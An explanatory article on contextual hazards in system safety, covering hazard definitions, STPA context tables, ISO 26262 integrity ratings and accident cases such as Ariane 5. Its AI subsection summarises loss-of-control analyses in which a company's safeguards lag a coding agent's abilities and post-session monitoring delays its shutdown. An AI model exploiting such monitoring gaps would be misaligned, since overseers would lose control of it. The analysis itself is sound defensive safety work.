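# Contextual hazards in autonomous systems: why the setting of an output decides much of its harm

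## What hazard, harm and context mean

A contextual hazard arises when a machine's output is harmless or correct in other settings but could cause harm in a particular one. The idea belongs mainly to system safety, the engineering discipline that identifies and controls hazards across a whole system, including its people and organisation. Researchers in human–computer interaction, who study how people use computers, work with a related idea called context of use. Specialists in both fields hold that nobody can judge whether an automated system's output is safe without knowing where it takes effect, who acts on it and what else is happening.

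*Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*, a set of slides by Nancy Leveson, describes a problem on Washington State ferries. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. On a street, that movement may well mean a thief is towing the car, but every parked car on a ferry moves with its engine off. The devices therefore disabled the rental cars during the crossing, and the drivers could not drive off at the far dock.

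Leveson, who teaches aeronautics at MIT, does not name the company. In 2017 GeekWire, a Seattle news site, reported what is probably the same problem: three cars from ReachNow, BMW's car-sharing service, got stuck on ferries in one evening, and two of them needed a tow. ReachNow told GeekWire that it suspected a security feature that reacts when a car moves with its engine off and its doors closed. While it tested a fix, the company advised customers to keep its cars off ferries, so it first changed the setting rather than the device. More than three years later, a car from another service would not restart on the same ferry system, and a deckhand told GeekWire that it kept 15 or 20 vehicles from boarding. The losses were small, but the case is useful because the device did what its designers wanted.

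System safety grew out of American military aviation after the Second World War. Leveson (2020), in the polemical paper *Safety III*, recounts that the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, with 8,547 deaths, and that pilots received most of the blame. Many aeronautical engineers doubted this and argued that safety, like stability, should be designed into an aircraft. The name "system safety" may date from a 1954 seminar paper by one of them, C. O. Miller. Ballistic missiles had no pilots, so their accidents could not be explained by pilot error. Within 18 months of the Atlas F fleet becoming operational, four of its 71 missiles blew up in their silos during tests. Nobody on the early missile projects was specifically responsible for the safety of the whole system, and problems at the interfaces between parts went unnoticed until too late. In 1966 the Department of Defense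 began to require a system safety programme in every development or modification contract.

### From output to harm

An output is anything a system emits that can affect the world, such as a command to a motor, an alarm, a credit score, a text or an action by a software agent. Harm is injury or loss to people, property, rights or the environment. Including rights owes more to law than to engineering, but engineers have long counted losses other than injuries and damaged equipment. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, defines an accident as an undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss, and lets the system's stakeholders decide which losses count. One such list, for a spacecraft bound for an icy moon, included microbes from Earth killing any local organisms and a later mission mistaking those microbes for native life. Few other machines could cause such losses, so even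 the list of harms depends on where the machine is going.

Between the output and the harm stands the hazard. For Leveson a hazard is a state of the system, or a set of conditions in it, that will lead to an accident if it coincides with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment. In schematic form:

hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ accident (loss)

A release of toxic gas from a chemical plant is a hazard on this definition. It becomes an accident if people are nearby and the wind blows towards them. If the wind blows out to sea, engineers call the event an incident, but the release is still a hazard. Because the definition assumes "worst-case" conditions, a designer cannot dismiss the hazard by arguing that the neighbours will probably be away.

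Other people use the word "hazard" differently. Pilots often call a mountain a hazard, whereas for Leveson the hazard is an aircraft flying too close to the mountain. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) defines a hazard more loosely, as a situation that could give rise to harm, and gives the example of a syringe pump set to the wrong dosage rate. Leveson objects to such definitions on practical grounds. Almost any state could lead to harm, including an aircraft being in the air, and designers of air traffic control cannot keep aircraft on the ground. She therefore reserves the word for states that the system should never be in, such as two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation, and this definition also covers the wrongly set syringe pump.

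Under Leveson's definition, context affects both whether an output creates a hazard and whether that hazard leads to a loss. On the ferry, the command to disable the car left it dead in a lane that had to clear, a hazard the same command does not create in a car park. Whether a loss followed then depended on further conditions, such as how many vehicles stood behind the car. The term "contextual hazard" concerns the step from output to hazard, although much loose talk about context covers only the step from hazard to loss.

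Where one step ends and the other begins depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. Leveson draws it around the chemical plant and defines the hazard as an uncontrolled release of chemicals, rather than as death or injury among the residents, because the plant's designers don't control the wind or where people live, and emergency planning may belong to local government. A government that draws the boundary around both plant and town faces more hazards, but also has more ways to deal with them, such as zoning, evacuation and medical care.

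Leveson concedes that the choice of boundary is arbitrary, but says a useful one includes the conditions over which the designer has some control. A manufacturer that wants fewer hazards can still draw a smaller boundary. If the boundary includes only the rental car, there is no hazard on the ferry, just a working anti-theft device. Leveson proposes that somebody analyse the larger system before the designers of the parts begin, and pass requirements down to them. That works for a missile programme with one customer, but it is harder to see who would have done it for a rental company and a ferry line that had no reason to talk to each other.

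Risk adds likelihood to this picture. Leveson builds it up in two stages:

hazard level = severity of the hazard, combined with the likelihood that it occurs

risk = hazard level, combined with exposure (how long the hazard lasts) and the likelihood that it leads to an accident

Much of the setting enters through the last term. If a town grows up to the fence of a plant that once stood in open country, the risk rises even though the tanks, the valves and the chance of a leak stay the same. Leveson gives no formula for combining the terms, and in her 2020 paper she warns against the common practice of equating risk with severity and probability, because it rules out every other way of assessing risk.

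### Five layers of context

Context means the conditions in which an output takes effect. Separating it into five layers helps because different people control them and researchers use different methods to study them.

When people think of context, they usually think first of the physical surroundings. Leveson's example is a gun, which a person may fire safely in a desert with nobody for hundreds of miles, but not in a crowded mall. The state of the machine is just as important and much easier to overlook. The software of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe, had to shut down the descent engines on landing. When the legs unfolded, their sensors produced a false signal, which the software registered as a touchdown. It then gave a command that would have been right on the ground, and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

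Context also includes the people involved and what they believe. In 2012 a Tu-204 airliner landed in Moscow so softly, and in such a strong crosswind, that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers stayed shut. The pilots believed the reversers were deploying as usual and added engine power to stop sooner. The power drove the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment.

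A function that is sensible in one task can be dangerous in another. Leveson's slides describe US Navy aircraft that were ferrying missiles. In a planned test, one pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. That substitution would presumably help a pilot in combat.

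The organisation is the layer furthest from the machine. Before the launch of a Milstar military satellite in 1999, somebody typed a constant in the guidance data as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. Signs of the error appeared in the data during launch preparations and the countdown, but nobody grasped what the readings meant. Management had greatly reduced the number of engineers on launch operations and given the rest few guidelines about what to monitor. The satellite, which cost about $800 million, ended up in a useless orbit. The readings were accurate, and a better-staffed team with defined duties might have acted on them.

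The layers affect one another. In Moscow, the crosswind affected the switches, which kept the reversers shut. The pilots believed the reversers had opened and increased engine power, which pushed the plane forward.

### Safety and reliability

These distinctions matter partly because a reliable machine can be unsafe. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a thing meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. A failure is a departure from those requirements, whereas safety is freedom from losses. A machine can therefore meet its requirements and still cause losses, or fail to meet them without causing any. Leveson gives examples of machines that are reliable and safe, reliable but unsafe, unreliable but safe, and neither reliable nor safe.

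| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable** | The gun in the desert | The gun in the mall; a chemical plant that meets its production target while it releases toxins |
| **Unreliable** | A part that fails into a safe state; an operator who breaks a procedure that would have caused an accident | A DC-10 airliner whose cargo door failed, after which the floor collapsed, the hydraulics failed and the aircraft crashed |

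Reliability and safety can conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure, so the damage may be worse. Leveson also cites a count by the software engineer Robyn Lutz of 387 errors found in testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors came mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected with the rest of the system. Better coding against the same requirements would not have removed them. Leveson acknowledges in a footnote that surroundings affect reliability too, since heat or magnetic interference can make a part fail. Her point is that engineers can measure a part's basic reliability on a bench, but not its safety.

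The best-documented case is the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. The system's design, particularly its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

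One software routine aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that the crew could restart the countdown quickly if it stopped in its last seconds (they used this once, in 1989). Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the software would stay the same as Ariane 4's. The routine calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which has a maximum of 32,767. The value never came near that limit on Ariane 4's path. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and the conversion overflowed.

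The specification also required the processor to report any such error and shut down, on the assumption that a fault meant broken hardware and that the backup would take over. But the backup ran identical software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then read a diagnostic message as flight data and swung the nozzles to full deflection to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

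Leveson treats this as a plain case of context, because the rocket changed around an unchanged unit. The inquiry report partly supports her. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the supplier "was only following the specification given to it". But Lions and the board also blame "specification and design errors in the software". The engineers had identified seven variables that could overflow and protected four. They left this one unprotected because they believed that it had a physical limit or a wide margin, without fully analysing what values it might take after lift-off. A unit that kept sending its best estimate, as the board recommended, would have been a better design on either rocket. It is therefore fair to blame the loss on both the unit's existing weakness and the new flight path that exposed it. Ariane 5 belongs in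 the "reliable but unsafe" cell of the table only if one takes the specification as given.

### Three claims of different strength

In an example closer to current AI, McDermid and colleagues write that the same humanoid robot poses "quite different risks" in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it may have to work in close contact with frail people who move unpredictably, so its makers must limit the force it can apply and take great care over the control software. In the factory it would mostly endanger the workers who service it, and the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they approach. The robot needs controls in both places, but the setting changes who could get hurt, how, and what would prevent it.

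Some people draw much stronger conclusions from such examples than others do. In what follows, L(o, c) is the expected loss when output o occurs in context c, and T is the largest expected loss that the people concerned will accept.

- **Context contributes to harm.** For some outputs, L(o, c) differs from one context to another.
- **An output cannot be classed as safe without its context.** For every output there is some realistic context in which L(o, c) exceeds T.
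- **Context often matters more than the output.** Across the cases that arise in practice, L often changes more when c varies and o stays fixed than when o varies and c stays fixed.

Few would dispute that context contributes to harm, and the cases of Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 are enough to prove it. AI researchers reached roughly the same view at a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the workshop's report, records a consensus that both safety and the degree of harm depend on context. Its main example is a robot that spills water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of a person who needs assistance. The report also lists scale, because a fault in a whole fleet of vehicles does more harm than one bad driver. Its remaining example, that "safety" means different things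 for programming languages and aircraft, is about the word and doesn't support the claim. The consensus shows that many researchers share the view, including many from control theory and formal verification, but it doesn't measure how much context contributes to harm.

The claim that no output can be classed as safe without its context covers every output, so accidents alone cannot prove it. The argument for it is theoretical. Leveson holds that safety is an emergent property, which arises from the relations between parts and does not exist in any single part. Nobody can tell whether a plant is safe by examining one valve, and she calls talk of the "safety of the valve" meaningless until one knows where the valve sits.

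Practice is a little less strict than the theory. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for automotive electronics, lets engineers analyse a "safety element out of context", a part whose final use they do not yet know. McDermid and colleagues report from experience that this is difficult. A flat electric motor might drive each wheel separately, or the rear axle, or only the rear wheels, and covering all the arrangements takes more work than analysing one real car. But the analysis is possible, and it produces a verdict that holds for a stated range of contexts. A supplier can honestly sell a part on that basis as long as it tells the buyer what the range is.

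The claim that every output is unsafe in some context implies that no output is unconditionally safe, but its supporters do not always notice that some outputs could still be unconditionally dangerous. Some might exceed T in nearly every realistic context, and instructions for making a bomb are the usual example. Leveson takes the stronger position that neither "safe" nor "dangerous" means anything without a context.

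The claim that context often matters more than the output is the hardest to support, and system safety researchers make little attempt to do so. Leveson declines to rank the causes of an accident by importance. She follows the injury researcher William Haddon, who argued for prioritizing the measures that will prevent the most future losses, however large or small the causes they address. Dividing harm between output and context is also logically difficult. When a gun goes off in a crowded mall, the shot and the crowd are both necessary for the injury, so asking what share of it belongs to the crowd is like asking how much of a field's area comes from its width. A comparison makes sense only over stated ranges of outputs and contexts. To make it, a researcher has to give the same output to different people or in different settings, then change the output while keeping the setting the same,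 and see which change affects the result more. An accident investigator cannot do this because an accident provides only one output in one context.

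## How hazard analysis finds commands that are dangerous only in some conditions

Engineers still designing a machine have more freedom than accident investigators, because they can ask what a single command would do in every situation they can think of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns that question into a procedure. Leveson developed it with the engineer John Thomas, based on her theory of why accidents happen.

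### Accidents as lost control

Most older methods of hazard analysis look for parts that might break. In fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories devised in 1961 for the Minuteman missile, the analyst starts with an unwanted event and works down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. For instance, a hot-water tank bursts if its relief valve sticks and its temperature control fails. Failure modes and effects analysis instead starts with a list of the ways each part can fail. These methods suit valves and relays, but they are poorly suited to software that does exactly what its specification requires in a situation nobody foresaw. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, complains that analysts often ignore software errors or put them in a box marked "software failure" without analyzing them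 further.

Leveson's theory, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of keeping a system within constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft or a maximum pressure in a tank. Losses come from inadequate control over those constraints. A broken valve can cause a loss of control, but so can a missing sensor, a wrong requirement or a manager who skips the training. STAMP therefore keeps the older explanation of accidents, component failure, and adds others.

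The basic unit of STAMP is the control loop. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its commands by applying a set of rules to its current model of the process. Loops can be layered, as when air traffic controllers direct pilots, pilots direct the aircraft's automation, and the automation moves the brakes and flaps.

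A 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows why hazard analysis should consider the conditions in which a command is given. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which reacted unexpectedly with the catalyst pellets and gave off gas. When the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, an automatic protection system closed the outlet to the flare to keep the liquid out, which also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), points out that the protective equipment worked as designed. Closing the outlet was the right response to a high liquid level, but it was disastrous here because a runaway reaction was filling the vessel with gas.

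Leveson then looks for weak control higher up. The plant's control system suited normal running but gave the operators little help during a restart. It did not show them how fast the temperature was rising, and they added heat because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly. Scientists had shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but nobody repeated the tests after the catalyst's composition changed. A fault tree could include any of these facts once somebody knew them, but STAMP gives the analyst a reason to look for them.

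### The four steps of STPA

In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) divide the method into four steps. Thomas's standard example, a train door controller, is simple enough to follow through all four.

The first step is to decide which losses matter and which hazards could lead to them. For the train, the losses are injuries to people who fall out, get hit by a closing door or cannot escape in an emergency. Thomas lists three hazards:

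- **H-1:** The doors close on a person in the doorway.
- **H-2:** The doors open when the train is away from a station or out of line with the platform.
- **H-3:** People cannot get out during an emergency.

Each hazard, turned round, gives a constraint on the whole system, for example that the doors must not close on anyone.

In the second step, the analyst draws the control loops, showing what each controller can command and what feedback it receives. The door controller, for example, has four commands: open, stop opening, close and stop closing. The drawing leaves out wiring and hardware, so a team can start the analysis before choosing them. Sometimes the drawing alone reveals a flaw, such as a controller that must decide without the feedback it needs.

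The third step is to look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

1. **The controller withholds it.** The doors stay shut when passengers need to evacuate.
2. **The controller gives it.** The doors open while the train is moving.
3. **The controller gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order.** The doors start to close before passengers have finished boarding.
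4. **The controller stops it too soon or keeps it up too long.** The doors stop closing before they are fully shut.

Leveson and Thomas call these four categories "provably complete", but "applied too long" was added to the list only in 2011, after Thomas's more systematic procedure revealed hazardous commands that analysts had missed.

In the fourth step, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how a controller could give an unsafe command or how a correct command could fail to take effect. The controller might close the doors on a passenger because a sensor has failed, because its signal arrives late, or because the designers never required a sensor in the doorway.

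The third step depends on writing down the context. In the handbook, every unsafe control action names the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the resulting hazard. One example, for an aircraft's automatic brakes, is "Autobrake provides Brake command during a normal takeoff". Without the last four words, the sentence describes the system's intended function. Leveson and Thomas add that if a command were unsafe in every context, engineers would never have included it in the design.

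Vague words about timing can hide the fact that an analyst has left out the context. Thomas's (2013) doctoral thesis gives the example of a space station's robotic arm that captures a visiting vehicle "too early", which engineers cannot design against. If the analyst instead writes that the arm captures the vehicle while the vehicle's thrusters are on, the engineers know what to prevent and can choose among several ways to do so.

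### Eight contexts for one command

To make sure that analysts don't simply write down the contexts that occur to them, Thomas gives the third step a formal structure. A hazardous control action has four elements:

(S, T, CA, C)

S is the controller, T is whether it gives or withholds the command, CA is the command, and C is the context. A context is a set of variables with one value each. The analyst takes the variables from the hazards. H-2 involves the platform and the train's position, and H-3 involves an emergency. If each variable has a fixed number of possible values, the number of contexts is the product of those numbers. For the command to open the doors, motion, emergency and alignment with the platform have two values each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts.

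Thomas merges rows where a variable makes no difference. Written out in full, his verdicts are as follows.

| Train | Emergency | Platform | If the controller opens the doors | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Aligned | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Moving | No | Not aligned | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Moving | Yes | Aligned | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Moving | Yes | Not aligned | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
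| Stopped | No | Aligned | Not hazardous | Hazardous if someone is in the doorway |
| Stopped | No | Not aligned | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Stopped | Yes | Aligned | Not hazardous, unless late | Hazardous |
| Stopped | Yes | Not aligned | Not hazardous, unless late | Hazardous |

The same command is hazardous in five contexts and acceptable in three, and in two of those three it is hazardous to withhold it. Inverting the hazardous entries gives the safety constraints:

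- The controller must not open the doors while the train is moving.
- It must not open them when the train has stopped away from a platform, unless there is an emergency.
- In an emergency it must open them within a set number of seconds after the train stops.
- When the train is at a platform and a person is in the doorway, it must open them again.

None of these constraints requires the doors to open at an ordinary stop. Missing a station inconveniences passengers, but inconvenience is not on Thomas's list of hazards. Thomas therefore derives this requirement from a parallel analysis of what the system is meant to achieve.

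The formal version can also find contradictions. For one controller and one command, let G(c) mean that giving the command in context c leads to a hazard, let W(c) mean that withholding it does, and let R(c) mean that the specification requires the command in that context. A safe specification has to satisfy two conditions:

G(c) ⇒ not R(c)

W(c) ⇒ R(c)

If G(c) and W(c) are both true, no specification can satisfy both, and the fault lies in the wider design. A fire on a moving train comes close to this, because open doors could kill people and closed doors could trap them with the fire. Thomas marks only the open doors as hazardous, assuming that passengers can walk to the next car. In a train without connecting doors, both choices would be hazardous, and the designers would have to change the cars or make the train brake at once.

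The table also relies on the analyst's judgement. Read literally, H-2 forbids opening the doors of a train stopped in a tunnel, even if the train is on fire. Thomas marks that row as not hazardous, presumably because escaping matters more than the drop to the track. Most people would agree, but the verdict does not follow from the three hazards as written.

### A wrong picture of the context

A controller can respond to its context only through its internal representation of that context, which STAMP terms the process model. In software this model consists of stored variables, and in a person it is what psychologists would call a mental model. Thomas therefore requires the process model to contain at least every variable in the context table. If the door controller receives no signal about the platform, it cannot distinguish a station from a tunnel, however well it is programmed.

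A variable can also be present but have the wrong value. The feedback may be false, late or missing, or the controller may misinterpret correct feedback. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft that lands on a wet runway after the crew has armed the automatic brakes. The wheels slide on the water and barely turn, so the software does not detect the landing and its process model still lists the aircraft as airborne. The software therefore leaves the brakes off, which would be correct in the air, and the aircraft runs down the runway without automatic braking. The sensor has measured wheel speed accurately and the software has followed its rules. In the opposite error, the Mars Polar Lander's software registered a landing that had not happened.

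The handbook therefore warns analysts to separate the real context from the controller's model of it. An unsafe control action should state the real condition, such as "during a normal takeoff". An error in the controller's model belongs in the loss scenario, as one of several possible causes. An analyst who writes that the brakes come on "when the software wrongly registers a landing" has already assumed one cause, and may overlook a wiring fault that would have the same effect.

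People make the same kind of mistake when feedback is missing. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals didn't break in the real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software left this movement out, so the pilots pressed the brakes harder and longer than necessary. The handbook recommends correcting the software so that pilots get the feedback they expect, although stronger pedals or better-trained pilots might also have reduced the breakages.

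### Applications to AI

An AI system's place in a control diagram can depend on how it is used. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three systems: a program that predicts late-onset sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. Formally, the sepsis program only advises and a clinician decides. But if the hospital requires doctors to follow its alerts, the program becomes a controller and the doctors carry out its commands. The policy changes the program's role, and therefore the list of unsafe control actions, without changing its calculation.

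Rismani and colleagues turned their experience into a guideline called PHASE, for Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems. Analysts using it count losses such as privacy and creativity alongside the usual injuries and damage, and consider what happens when retraining or wider use changes a system faster than its safeguards change. They also trace harms to their source. If a baby dies after a misdiagnosis, the trouble may have started with gaps in the training data, with the model, or with a doctor who misunderstood the alert. An accuracy test of the model alone could come out well and still miss the doctor's misunderstanding. The study shows that analysts can carry out STPA on quite different kinds of AI, but it did not test whether the hospitals or developers involved then had fewer accidents.

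Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) also applied the method to the fear that people will lose control of AI systems. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, they asked how AI could undermine each part of the control loop. They tried the resulting prompts on the example of an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They used a simple loop and left out multi-agent and self-modifying systems.

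Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, give a more complete example. They imagined a leading AI company whose own engineers use an AI agent to write code, and pieced together its safeguards from public documents. Their diagram has three controllers, namely the safety and security team, the software engineer and the agent, all acting on the company's code. One of their hazards runs from loss to constraint like this:

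| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Loss | People lose control over the company's code or infrastructure |
| Hazard | The safeguards are too weak for what the model can really do, or for how independently it acts |
| Constraint | Safeguards must always match or exceed the model's real abilities and autonomy |
| If the hazard occurs anyway | The company must detect the mismatch, then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model |
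| Unsafe control action | The safety team shuts the agent down too late, after it has produced something harmful |
| Loss scenarios | The approval procedure is slow, or the warning sits in a queue |

The order to shut down the agent is correct but dangerously delayed, even though every person and program in the chain may be working as intended. Such delays are plausible because both Anthropic and OpenAI have described monitoring that reviews an agent's work after the session ends. Testing the model by itself would not measure how long a warning takes to reach someone who can act on it.

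By Thomas's standard, though, an analyst still has to define "too late" with a number or a condition. Carlucci and colleagues could hardly do that for an imaginary company, and they present their hazards as candidates that a real developer would have to check.

Another, more fundamental difference is that engineers chose all four of the train door controller's commands, while a coding agent can write almost any command, so nobody can make a context table for each one. Carlucci and colleagues avoid this problem by working at a high level, and their main example concerns an order that people give. The handbook's remark that engineers would leave out a command that was always unsafe also doesn't apply to a coding agent, because nobody chose its possible outputs one by one.

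### Comparisons with other methods

Leveson and Thomas write that in many comparisons with fault trees, failure-mode analysis and other methods, STPA found every cause the older methods found, and many more, and took much less time and money. Their summary contains no counts, and they developed the method themselves.

The best quantitative comparison is with another rival method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a plant and asks what would follow from each deviation, such as no flow in a pipe. Jamal and colleagues (2022), whose work Leveson describes in detail, compared the two methods on the carbon dioxide removal system of a fertiliser plant. An experienced HAZOP team had studied the system before the plant opened and recommended 436 actions. The team missed the need to cut off a supply of seal gas when one unit, the methanator, tripped, and this omission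 contributed to a later hydrogen fire at the plant.

A second team, which did not know about the fire, then applied STPA using the same kind of design information. The team was less than half the size of the first, had less than half the time and knew the plant less well. It identified the causes of the fire and the corrections that would have prevented it.

This is good evidence that STPA can find something that experts using another method overlook. The STPA team did not know the answer, and the study checked its findings against a real accident. But the study covers only one plant and one fire, and Thomas apparently co-wrote it. Leveson does not say how many other recommendations the STPA team made or how useful they were. She says that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist and asks for more. The result also can't settle how STPA compares with fault trees, because HAZOP only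 partly resembles them.

### Labour, judgement and missing contexts

Thomas calls the context tables a "brute-force" approach and admits that they take time. Adding a variable for whether someone is in the doorway doubles the eight contexts to 16. Ten variables with two values each would give 1,024 contexts for every command. Software can generate the combinations, so engineers only have to remove the harmless ones. Analysts can also begin with broad variables and refine them later. The fertiliser study suggests that the work is manageable by industry standards.

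Learning enough about a system may take longer than filling in the tables. For the insulin case, the PHASE study's lead author met researchers monthly for eight months. The image generator analysis involved eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. Carlucci and colleagues saved some labour by having one instance of a language model propose loss scenarios and another group them. They warn that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

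The results depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts with the same documents would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, and say that STPA at least records each judgement for others to examine. That is a fair defence, since a reader can see how Thomas's table classifies the burning train in the tunnel and dispute it. But the record helps less with a hazard that the analyst missed. Rismani and colleagues suggest that several different analysts work separately and compare their lists.

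STPA also produces no probabilities, which its developers think is right. Analysts must assume the worst case, so they can't dismiss an unsafe command on the grounds that a backup would probably catch it. Thomas argues that assigning a probability to a software error makes little sense, because engineers should fix an error they know about, and if they don't know about it, a number between 0 and 100 per cent only expresses their ignorance. Such estimates are no better suited to human behaviour that depends on context. Before the Texas City refinery explosion of 2005, operators bypassed a venting procedure. Supervisors had encouraged this because it saved time and had worked before, but to an outsider it might look like a random lapse.

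Confident estimates have been wrong. The maker of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries calculated that cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Engineers treated the two O-rings in the space shuttle Challenger's booster joint as independent safeguards, but the cold affected both.

These cases show that people can calculate probabilities badly, but that is no reason to abandon them. A company with 50 unsafe control actions and money to prevent ten has to choose. The handbook lets it rank them by the losses they could cause, but that treats a context that arises every day like one that arises once a century. Carlucci and colleagues do not rank their hazards because the public has no data on how often the relevant situations occur, and they leave the ranking to developers who have such records. That seems the better approach,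 since STPA can supply the list and frequencies can help to order it where somebody has measured them.

The hardest problem is identifying all the relevant variables. Thomas acknowledges that the method relies on the user to do this, and a table can be complete for the variables it lists but still omit one that matters. His table records whether the train is in line with the platform, but not which side the platform is on. A controller could therefore satisfy every constraint above and still open the doors onto the opposite track. An analyst might catch this by asking, as the handbook advises, whether a command could act in the wrong direction.

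Such a prompt might not have helped at Moerdijk, where both designers and operators believed the catalyst could not react. For cases like that, Leveson recommends writing down the assumptions behind a hazard analysis and watching for changes that would make them false. A periodic check on the catalyst's composition might have revealed the danger, even though nobody had imagined the explosion.

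## Operating situations and limits for autonomous machines

Carmakers already use the frequencies that STPA leaves out. Under the automotive standard ISO 26262, engineers pair each hazard with an operational situation, a scenario that can occur during a vehicle's life. They then rate the pair, which is called a "hazardous event". The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of a car's lights going out on a dark, winding country road. The same failure at noon on a city street would be a separate hazardous event with a much lower rating.

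Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, quote the standard's definition of a hazard as a potential source of harm from malfunctioning behaviour. By that definition, sudden unwanted braking is itself a hazard. Leveson would call the braking an output, and the hazard would be the car standing still in fast traffic. The difference hardly affects the ratings, because they apply to the malfunction and the situation together.

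### Rating one malfunction in two places

Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that are fatal or may be).
- Exposure runs from E0 (the situation almost never arises) to E4 (it takes up more than a tenth of driving time, or arises on nearly every trip).
- Controllability runs from C0 (people can generally avoid the harm) to C3 (fewer than nine in ten could).

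Together the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A, the least demanding, to D. The level sets how strictly engineers must specify, build and test the parts involved. The standard gives the results in a table, but adding the class numbers produces the same answer:

S + E + C = 10 ⇒ D; 9 ⇒ C; 8 ⇒ B; 7 ⇒ A; 6 or less ⇒ no level, only ordinary quality management

If any of the three ratings is zero, no level applies.

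Aptiv's *What Is Automotive Functional Safety?* uses undesired braking by a collision-mitigation system as its example of a hazard that engineers must consider in several driving scenarios. A fault might make a car brake hard with nothing in front of it. On a busy motorway, a lorry may be close behind at 90 km/h, leaving neither driver time to prevent a crash. In a car park, the car behind is moving at walking pace, and almost any driver could stop it in time. The class values below are illustrative, and competent teams might well choose different ones.

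| Unintended hard braking | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy motorway | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | D |
| Car park | S1 | E4 | C1 | 6 | None |

The fault and the brakes are the same in both rows, but the standard requires its strictest engineering for one and nothing special for the other. Since the same braking system has to work in both places, it must meet level D everywhere. Engineers could also make the output depend on the context, for instance by limiting how long the software may brake at full force at motorway speed, but that would weaken the system when there really is something in the road.

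Exposure is the easiest rating to manipulate. "Busy motorway" is E4, but "busy motorway at night in heavy rain with a lorry one second behind" might be E2, which lowers the sum to 8 and the level to B. An analyst who divides motorway driving into enough narrow situations can lower the level for each one, even though the same driver will meet them all.

Koopman and Widen call the controllability rating "potentially problematic" for uncrewed vehicles. The rating lowers the assessed risk when a person can steer or brake out of danger. When the car is empty, only people outside it can act to avoid harm, and they may have no idea what it is about to do.

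### Parts without a vehicle

The ratings apply to a vehicle in a situation, so they are hard to apply for a company that sells only a part. If the flat electric motor in McDermid, Jia and Habli's example drives one rear wheel and loses power, the wheel on the other side keeps driving and the car may swerve. If the motor drives the whole axle, the same failure mostly slows the car down. A driver can handle slowing more easily than swerving, so controllability differs between the two arrangements, and the required level may differ too.

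The supplier can build every motor for the worst arrangement and charge more for it. It can also state the arrangements it assumed and rely on the carmaker to check them, which is cheaper but less reliable, as the gap in Ariane 5's specification showed.

### Danger without a fault

A car can be dangerous even when every part works. Koopman and Widen describe a driverless taxi that was following a long bus with a pivot in the middle. The taxi's software tracked the front half of the bus but disregarded the back half, and the taxi drove into it. The safety standard ISO 26262 deals poorly with such a case because, as they point out, it implicitly assumes that a system that carries out its design perfectly will be safe.

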